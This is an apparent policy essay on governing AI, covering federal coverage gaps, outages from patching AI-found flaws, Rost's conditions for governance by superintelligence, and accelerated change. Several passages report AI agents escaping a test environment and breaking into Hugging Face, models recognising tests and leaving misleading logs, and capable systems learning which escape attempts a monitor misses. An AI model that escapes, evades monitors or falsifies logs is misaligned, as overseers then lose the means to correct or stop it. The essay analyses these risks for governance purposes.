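*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI oversight held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Two of the hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes. The other four had broader titles, such as *Rules for Artificial Intelligence*, that don't show how the senators divided their time between present harms and superintelligence.

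The most systematic evidence on the federal government comes from Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They took 684 federal documents on AI, both proposed and adopted, from January 2020 to January 2026, and recorded which of 24 risks and 14 sectors each one covered. For every pair of a risk and a sector, they compared two numbers:

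- how vulnerable experts thought the sector was to that risk, rescaled to run from 0 to 1
- the share of documents about that risk that mentioned the sector.

If experts rate hospitals 4 out of 5 for some risk, the first number is 0.75. If a fifth of the documents on that risk mention health care, the gap is 0.75 minus 0.2, or 0.55. Nearly every pair of risk and sector has a gap, since few documents mention every sector, so the gaps are useful only for ranking sectors against one another.

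Experts thought health care and finance were highly vulnerable, but the documents covered them less than national security or public administration. That seems to support critics who say present harms are neglected. But the documents also rarely discussed dangers from many AI agents interacting, as happened at Hugging Face. Federal attention went mainly to security, reliability and governance, and some risks that matter to each side received little.

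Hung and colleagues warn that a gap in the documents they collected does not prove that protection is missing, because the collection generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without being about it, including most of the medical device law that the FDA enforces. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, coded the documents after a trial on six that human experts had also coded. The study counts documents and does not measure money or staff.

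Spending on frontier AI is too small to have left other programmes short of money. CAISI's $10 million a year is about 0.15% of the FDA's budget of roughly $7 billion. Moving all of it to medical devices would pay for a few dozen reviewers and end the government's main programme for testing unreleased models. The two bodies are more likely to compete for machine learning engineers, because both need them and neither pays as much as companies do.

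### Whether one concern displaced the other

The claim that talk of superintelligence is a distraction requires that it has caused people to pay less attention to present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges this claim step by step. In one version, warnings of extinction increase hype and investment in AI, which then divert attention from current harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. Even if the warnings did attract investment, it would not follow that this led anyone to neglect present harms.

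Recent history gives some evidence that attention to existential risk was not crowding out protection against present harms. Brookings observed that governments had already moved away from existential risk by the Paris AI summit of February 2025, but protection against present harms did not then improve. The US government dismissed FDA device reviewers that same month and ordered a legal campaign against state AI laws in December. Brennen describes a near total collapse of broad state protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026, with Colorado's retreat as the main example. The EU's decision to postpone its duties for high-risk uses but not those for general-purpose models might look like crowding out, but the Commission blamed late technical standards.

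Spending cuts and the wish to promote AI explain these losses better than fear of superintelligence does. The same two pressures have also hurt work on frontier models, since CAISSI has stopped publishing its safety reports and has no permanent director. Fear of superintelligence may still have distracted governments somewhat from present harms. The timing can't rule this out, because governments change course for many reasons at once.

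### Tools for both dangers

In the model, a tool that reduces both dangers avoids the trade-off, because each pound spent on it helps with both. The table compares the most commonly proposed tools.

| Tool | Use against present harms | Use against frontier dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A hospital reports missed strokes | A developer reports an agent that left its test environment |
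| Independent testing | Outsiders check accuracy on real patients | Outsiders check dangerous abilities and safeguards |
| Whistleblower protection | An employee reveals hidden error rates | An employee reveals a skipped safety check |
| Incident team | Traces a fault through many hospitals | Contains an agent and preserves its records |
| Clinical trial | Shows whether patients do better | Almost none |
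| Fire drill | Prepares crews to work without cameras | Almost none |
| Limit on training | Little, since existing models stay in use | Delays more capable models |

Two incidents make it easier to judge whether the first four work for both. Epic's sepsis model missed two thirds of the cases at the University of Michigan's hospital while hundreds of hospitals were using it. OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and OpenAI did not detect this until 19 July, according to AND Magazine's *Part 2*.

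Incident reporting would have done little at first in either case, because a missed case of sepsis looks like an ordinary illness getting worse and OpenAI had not noticed its problem. Whistleblower protection would probably not have helped either. No employee is known to have been hiding the problem, and the Michigan researchers published their findings without needing protection.

Independent testing exposed the sepsis model's flaws, and it could have done so before hospitals relied on the model. At OpenAI, the agents escaped during a test of their hacking skills, so another test would have added to the danger unless someone had first checked the test environment. An incident team would have been useful at OpenAI within hours of detection, but less so at Michigan, where fixing the problem required statisticians more than emergency responders.

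Fewer experts can work on both kinds of danger than the table suggests. But investigating either kind requires records and the right to read them. Outsiders learned what had gone wrong from patient records in Michigan and from agents' logs in OpenAI's offices. A law that made companies keep such records and let qualified outsiders examine them would have helped in both cases, even though a doctor could not have interpreted the logs.

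American lawmakers tend to design legal tools for either present harms or superintelligence, even when the same tool could address both. California's SB 53, for example, protects employees who warn of a catastrophe but generally not those who warn that a chatbot gives bad medical advice. Widening the protection would require few extra staff.

### How frontier capability reaches ordinary services

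When a hospital buys a product built on a leading model, it also gets any flaws in that model. Capabilities also spread as they become cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required.

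AI can affect a service that doesn't use it, because AI has become very good at finding flaws in the ordinary software that everyone depends on. Microsoft's monthly security release addressed 1,235 flaws in November 2026, up from 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). Researchers and companies have published more than 100,000 software flaws this year, over twice last year's total, and a security researcher quoted in the article attributes most of the increase to AI.

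When a flaw is discovered, defenders race to fix it before attackers use it. If they patch immediately, a fix they have not fully tested may break a system, but if they test for longer, attackers may use the flaw first, sometimes within days of its disclosure.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November, a series of large computer systems failed. TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026) reports that, by one researcher's count, this was the worst run of failures since August 2013.

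| Date | System | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 (email and office software) | A hidden defect in a network fix, a surge in traffic and reduced server capacity |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A newly installed router flooded the air traffic control network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | A faulty internal update |
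| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance, or, according to Jay Clayton, a security patch |

The aviation failure stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide halt in 25 years. According to government and company statements collected in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

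Officials have directly linked only the NSA's failure to AI. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems had not come back up after being patched for flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide. Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, reports that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees suspect the rush to patch such flaws contributed to other outages. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, rejected Clayton's description of the incidents as unrelated. Both could be right, since two systems can fail for different technical reasons while their engineers are under the same pressure.

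More patches could mean more outages even if each patch is as reliable as before. If each patch has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious fault, the chance that at least one in a month's release does so is 1 − 0.999⁶³, or 6%, for 63 patches and 71% for 1,235. The 0.1% rate is invented, and patches released together are not independent, but the risk would still rise with the number of patches. Haste would also make each patch more likely to cause a fault. An Observer columnist who advises technology executives describes the same staff handling security fixes, long-planned upgrades and new AI projects, with nobody to tell them which comes first.

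The Microsoft failure showed how quickly such a fault reaches patients. According to Búsqueda's *La falla mundial de Microsoft afecta a hospitales* (2026), a British union official said that staff answering medical and emergency calls could not pass on patient information in the usual way and that a backlog was building. Urgent callouts seemed to be safe. WOKV's *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026) reports that a Toronto hospital network lost some of its email but said that patient care was unaffected.

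In the United States, managing a surge of software patches falls mainly to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and no medical or frontier AI regulator has that job. The administration has sharply cut the agency's staff and budget. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Congress that new technology lets the agency meet its mission anyway, but did not name the technology. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, considers fast patching vital and wants institutions to prepare better for disruption. Rebuilding the agency is one of the better examples of spending that serves both purposes, because it would help hospitals now and also help contain an escaped AI agent.

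### RAND's case against watching only the leaders

An October 2026 essay from the research organisation RAND argues that governing a handful of leading developers misses most of the problem. Millions of models, agents and applications are already in use, many of them with public weights, and they are spreading faster than any government can track. The essay attributes their power less to exceptional intelligence than to ordinary intelligence combined with cheap copying, speed and enormous memory. It argues that together these systems already form a "distributed superintelligence".

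That phrase stretches the usual meaning of superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly everything. Ordinary models, however many there are, do not necessarily meet that standard. Many of these systems are also already subject to laws on fraud, medical devices and discrimination.

RAND's practical point is stronger. Rules that cover only the largest developers, like the strictest ones in California's SB 53, don't apply to a small firm that runs thousands of agents on a free model. The Hugging Face break-in supports part of RAND's argument, because the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack achieved together what one might not have achieved alone. But they all belonged to a leading developer, and finding them didn't require tracking millions of applications. Governments still have good reason to watch the leading developers most closely, since dangerous new abilities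 usually appear in their systems first.

### Adapting to AI as well as controlling it

If governments cannot control every model, they can make society harder to hurt. Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation: reducing the harm from AI without changing which abilities exist or who has them. (The essay *AI as Normal Technology* also favours resilience.) They distinguish three kinds of measure, which a fire service could use against criminals who attack its dispatch system with AI:

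- Avoidance makes the attack less likely, for example through a credible threat of prosecution.
- Defence makes the attack less likely to succeed, for example by keeping the dispatch network separate from office email.
- Remedy limits the damage after a successful attack, for example with radios and paper maps that crews have practised using.

These measures work whether the attacker uses a leading model, a free one or no AI at all. They also leave useful models available. Blocking a model's knowledge of viruses might hinder a terrorist, but would also hinder medical students and vaccine researchers.

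Adaptation has to keep up with the threat. If avoidance, defence and remedy each halve the expected damage, an eighth of it remains. If AI then makes attacks 20 times as frequent, the total damage rises to two and a half times its original level. Patching is a form of defence, and hurried defence can also do harm, as the NSA's outage showed.

Controls on release can give defenders time, as they did when Anthropic delayed releasing its Mythos models. A hospital that spends two weeks testing its patches benefits from such a delay even if the delay doesn't stop anyone from building a more capable model.

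Bernardi and colleagues also apply their method to a gradual loss of control, in which people hand more and more decisions to AI. Adaptation is promising as long as people can still take those decisions back, for instance because a fire service has kept enough dispatchers who can work without the software. It offers much less against a superintelligence that could stop them, because people must be free to carry out the remedies.

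## Overseeing systems more capable than their overseers

More money would let a regulator hire testers, buy computing power and read more of a developer's records, but that would be of limited use if nobody on its staff could understand what the AI was doing. Legislatures have long faced a milder version of this problem when leaving decisions to experts who know much more than they do.

### How legislatures control experts

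Few members of the British Parliament could explain how the Bank of England forecasts inflation, yet Parliament has let the Bank set interest rates on its own since 1998. Parliament can control the Bank without following the Bank's calculations. The government sets an inflation target, currently 2%, and shoppers could tell from food prices that inflation was too high when it reached 11% in October 2022. When inflation is more than one percentage point off target, the Bank's governor has to explain why in a public letter. Members of Parliament also question the Bank's officials in committee. The government chooses the next governor, and Parliament can take back the power to set rates by changing the law.

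None of this prevents mistakes. In 2021 the Bank wrongly expected the rise in prices to be temporary. Politicians could not have made a better forecast, but they could still see the mistake, ask why it happened and consider changing the Bank's instructions.

A legislature controls a medicines agency even though it can't repeat the agency's analysis of a drug trial. It can find out whether patients are being harmed, make the agency's head testify and rewrite the law. These controls are weakest when harm takes decades to appear, as it did with asbestos.

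### Rost's six conditions

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Tony Rost argues that such controls depend on the people who govern and the people they govern having roughly similar minds, an assumption political theorists never had to mention. For example, a determined citizen can follow a judge's 200-page opinion, though it may be difficult.

To see what happens without that similarity, Rost imagines giving a superintelligence a limited public job, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Elected governments keep their other powers, must renew its mandate regularly and may suspend or dissolve it. Rost also assumes that the system tries to do its job, so the difficulties do not come from a hostile AI. The arrangement has to meet all six of these conditions:

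| Condition | What it requires | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Non-domination | Citizens can effectively challenge it | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It decides only what lower levels of government cannot handle | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Government still works if the system breaks down | Fails, but better design might help |
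| Accountability | It has to explain itself and can face consequences | Depends mainly on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |

Subsidiarity fails because there always seems to be good reason to give more work to a system that is better at everything. Legislatures would vote to give it new tasks, and in a crisis it might exceed its mandate and be forgiven because it succeeded. Problems also overlap, so a mandate to prevent pandemics could grow to include farming and air travel. Courts could enforce written limits, but only if the limits were binding. In the EU, national parliaments can object that a proposed law should be left to them, but the European Commission may go ahead anyway. When 12 parliaments objected to a proposal in 2012, the Commission withdrew it but gave a different reason.

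Resilience fails because everyone would depend on one system. A government could instead use several systems that check one another, and keep its own staff able to do the work without them.

The problem of legitimacy is harder to solve. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, although its maker kept the formula secret. A law could force the company to publish the formula, but disclosure would not help if people could see all of a superintelligence's reasoning and still not understand it.

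The idea of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it. The usual remedy is to reform the institution that holds the power, for example by replacing officials or narrowing their powers. But if an AI system can dominate people because it is so much more capable than they are, changing its mandate does not remove the cause.

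Corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, has a precedent in the Roman dictatorship. The Romans could give a dictator emergency powers for up to six months, and Cincinnatus is said to have resigned after 16 days. A dictator who stayed on risked opposition from other powerful Romans. A superintelligence might have no opponent strong enough to threaten it, so its designers would have to make it accept correction, and nobody has yet shown how to guarantee that.

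Rost's most useful point for regulators is that separate controls can fail together. Suppose that judging results, demanding reasons and threatening to withdraw power each fail to stop a serious mistake one time in five. If they fail independently, all three fail only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If they all depend on the same overseers understanding the system, all three could fail 20% of the time, or 25 times as often. Hiring more inspectors does little to reduce that figure if they understand the system no better than the existing ones.

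One objection is that Rost gets this result by definition, since a system that nobody can understand will fail any test that requires understanding. Rost replies that the test isn't rigged, because the same six conditions give mixed results for human institutions. But that doesn't show that a real superintelligence would be impossible to understand, since it might be able to explain its conclusions in steps that people can follow. Rost accepts that if the only obstacle is a lack of tools for reading the system's reasoning, the legitimacy problem becomes an engineering problem.

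### Governing a superintelligence and being governed by one

Rost's test is about being governed by a superintelligence, so the legitimacy problem doesn't apply directly to regulating frontier developers. The regulator's task is to keep a company's system within limits while people go on making the public decisions, and it can do part of this without understanding the system. For example, a minister who refuses to allow a model can say that the evidence of its safety is poor, and any citizen can follow that reason.

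Accountability and corrigibility still matter when a system is more capable than its overseers, because a regulator needs to know what the system has done and be able to stop it. There is also still a danger that controls fail together. A developer may test a model, log its actions and ask employees what they have noticed. If the model recognises tests and leaves misleading logs, and the employees rely on those logs, all three sources of evidence could be wrong for the same reason. METR already doubts that its methods would detect a higher risk at Anthropic, whose models are far from superintelligent.

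The principle of non-domination applies partly to AI systems more capable than their overseers. A system that can override people can do so whether or not a constitution gives it a role. A company that controlled such a system could also dominate everyone else, though a government could at least try to reform the company.

The two situations can also merge gradually. If dispatch software is right more often than the dispatchers, the dispatchers may soon approve every recommendation. Officially they would still make the decisions, but after ten years few of them might know how to disagree with the software.

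### Checking an answer and finding one

People can often check an answer they could not have found. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 could divide 8,051 by each prime number in turn and would succeed on the 23rd try. Someone given the answer, 83 × 97, can check it with one multiplication.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a much larger example. Lean checked every step of a proof that no person had read. People still had to check that the statement being proved was really the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is tiny compared with the proof. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* adds that leading mathematicians are beginning to understand it. This counts somewhat against Rost, because AI produced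 something incomprehensible and then helped people understand it.

People can check an answer without learning much from it, however. Terence Tao said of the original proof, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. The volume of results is also a problem. In October OpenAI released more than 700 papers with solutions or progress on 372 families of open problems, Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?* reports. Sahai (2026) warns in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* that all research mathematicians will now learn how it feels to be unable to keep up.

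Few public decisions can be checked as exactly as a proof in Lean. A computer can prove that dispatch software meets its written specification, for instance that it never sends the same engine to two fires at once, but it can't prove that the specification is what the town needs. Somebody has to decide how much risk to firefighters is acceptable to save a house, and people disagree about that. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. A government in that position could end up with software that has been proven to meet the wrong specification.

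Where there is no proof, a government can judge a system by its record. This works for frequent decisions with visible results, but it takes a lot of evidence to rule out rare disasters. To be 95% confident that a system makes a disastrous decision less than once in 10,000 times, a government needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

decisions in a row without a disaster. A dispatch centre that makes 80 decisions a day would need about a year. A head of government who wants advice during a nuclear crisis will never have such a record to go on. The calculation also assumes that the system will go on behaving as it did during the trial, and a system that was waiting for a better opportunity would not.

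Experts who can explain AI's results may become more valuable. Campante's *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less* describes an experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Readers who had tried to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones trusted the newspaper less but visited its site more often, apparently because reliable sources had become scarcer. A regulator might likewise need good mathematicians or doctors more as AI improves, even if they understand only part of what the AI does.

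### Using AI to oversee AI

If people can't keep up with an AI system, another AI might monitor it for them. The overseer doesn't have to be as capable as the system it monitors. For example, a simple program can block every attempt to copy a model's weights to an outside computer, whatever the reason for the attempt.

The odds can favour the overseer. If an AI monitor catches 99% of escape attempts, a system that tries once has a 1% chance of success, and one that tries many times will almost certainly be caught early. But catching an attempt helps only if people respond to the first alarm by shutting the system down, rather than fixing that one weakness and continuing to run it. A more capable system might also work out which attempts the monitor misses, and then the 99% figure would no longer apply.

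The government also has to be able to trust the monitor, as it does any AI it uses in its own work. A regulator could test the monitor by planting errors, as it might to test human reviewers, but this covers only the kinds of fault people have thought of. A monitor can also accept claims too readily, as METR found when it investigated OpenAI's agents. Monitoring by AI is still well worth having, because no human staff could read hundreds of millions of transcripts, but it is weak evidence of safety when the monitor is the only check.

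### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that people will face a superintelligence they cannot control. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity. They expect AI to bring large changes, but over decades, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and learn what is safe. Factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after the first power station opened, until their owners rearranged them around it.

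They also argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change the world, and that people gain power by using tools. The right comparison is therefore between AI alone and people assisted by AI, and they doubt that AI alone will be far ahead at many real tasks. Where a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers already build narrow automatic systems and leave people in charge of the whole. Audits, automatic shutdowns and strict limits on what a system can access would likewise keep people in charge of AI.

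Their forecasts have had mixed results so far. The economy has behaved much as they expected. In May 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* cited average economic growth and American unemployment below 5%. Hospitals and regulators have also moved slowly, but the public has moved much faster, for example by using chatbots for health advice.

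Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026 and found a statistical tie. The professionals had been far ahead in spring 2025. The prediction still holds, but it may not if AI improves as much again over the next year. In mathematics, AI has already gone well beyond what people could do with earlier tools. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that mathematics is an unusually favourable case for AI, because a proof is easy to check and a wrong one harms nobody.

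The most important uncertainty is whether AI will speed up its own development. In his 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defends the AI as Normal Technology framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. People who worry about superintelligence expect exactly that kind of discontinuity, and METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled gives their view some support. But an August essay by Narayanan and his coauthor, listed in *At a glance*, concludes from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

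Slow adoption is also less reassuring about deliberate attacks, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company first. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in their May essay and recommend making society more resilient, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals find flaws in their software. They oppose strict limits on who may have powerful models, partly because they think such limits would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months. But they admit that resilience requires Congress and many agencies to work well together, and that the US government is bad at this. Today's institutions would therefore need to improve even if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

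Others draw the opposite conclusion and want governments to prohibit superintelligence. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* argues that even a superintelligence that did what people wanted would create strong pressure to hand it more and more decisions, that nobody has a good plan for resisting that pressure, and that building one without such a plan would be reckless. Because this argument doesn't require the system to be hostile, it is harder to answer with better testing. Like Rost's, it depends on such a system being possible, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

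### A century of change in ten years

Even a government that understood AI perfectly might act too late. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that AI's total intellectual work is growing more than 500 times as fast, or roughly 25-fold each year. At that rate, if AI did 1% as much research as people do now, it would do a quarter as much after one year and about six times as much after two.

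"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates accelerated change with a thought experiment in which everything from 1925 to 2025 happens in the ten years after 1925. An American president elected in 1924 would have faced the Second World War, the first atomic bombs and the Cuban missile crisis in a single term. The missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a much riskier course.

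The difficulty is that institutions would not speed up along with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to people being awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day while the world carries on as usual. They mention that the FDA must announce meetings of its outside advisers at least 15 days in advance, which may have delayed the first COVID-19 vaccine in the United States. The table applies their tenfold acceleration to this notice period and other examples.

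| Procedure | Time it takes | Equivalent amount of change at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an FDA advisory meeting | 15 days | 5 months |
| A 60-day public comment period on a new rule | 2 months | 20 months |
| Time between US presidential elections | 4 years | 40 years |
| US antitrust case against Microsoft, from filing to approved settlement (1998–2002) | 4½ years | 45 years |
| EU duties for high-risk AI, from proposal to planned start (2021–2027) | 6½ years | 65 years |

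Elections would become a weaker control, because voters would choose a government without knowing most of the questions it would have to decide, and some of its decisions might be impossible to reverse by the next election. Courts develop the law one dispute at a time, and the technology in a case might have disappeared by the time an appeal ended. An agency that asked the public to comment on a draft rule might have to rewrite the draft before the comments arrived.

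The acceleration would probably be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to be fastest in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, and slower where experiments take time. Events in 2026 have fit this so far. AI has transformed mathematics within months, while drug trials still take as long as patients take to get better or worse. Medicines regulators may therefore have more time to adapt than software security agencies, which already face large numbers of flaws found by AI. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says bottlenecks like these will spread AI's effects over decades. If he is right, MacAskill and Moorhouse's timetable is far too short for society as a whole, though it could still be right for some fields.

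Governments can sometimes move fast. In 2008 Congress approved a $700 billion rescue of the financial system less than three weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. They can also make decisions in advance. After automated trading contributed to a stock market crash in May 2010, American regulators introduced automatic pauses in trading for any share whose price moves too sharply. Legislators could similarly decide now which test result would lead to a model's suspension, who could lift the suspension and how soon a court would have to review it.

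Rules made in advance work only for dangers someone has foreseen. For other dangers, a legislature would have to give officials broad powers to act before justifying their actions. Rost warns that such emergency powers tend to expand and last longer than intended. The legislature could make them expire unless renewed, but if change came ten times faster than it does today, a six-month power would cover as much change as five years do now.
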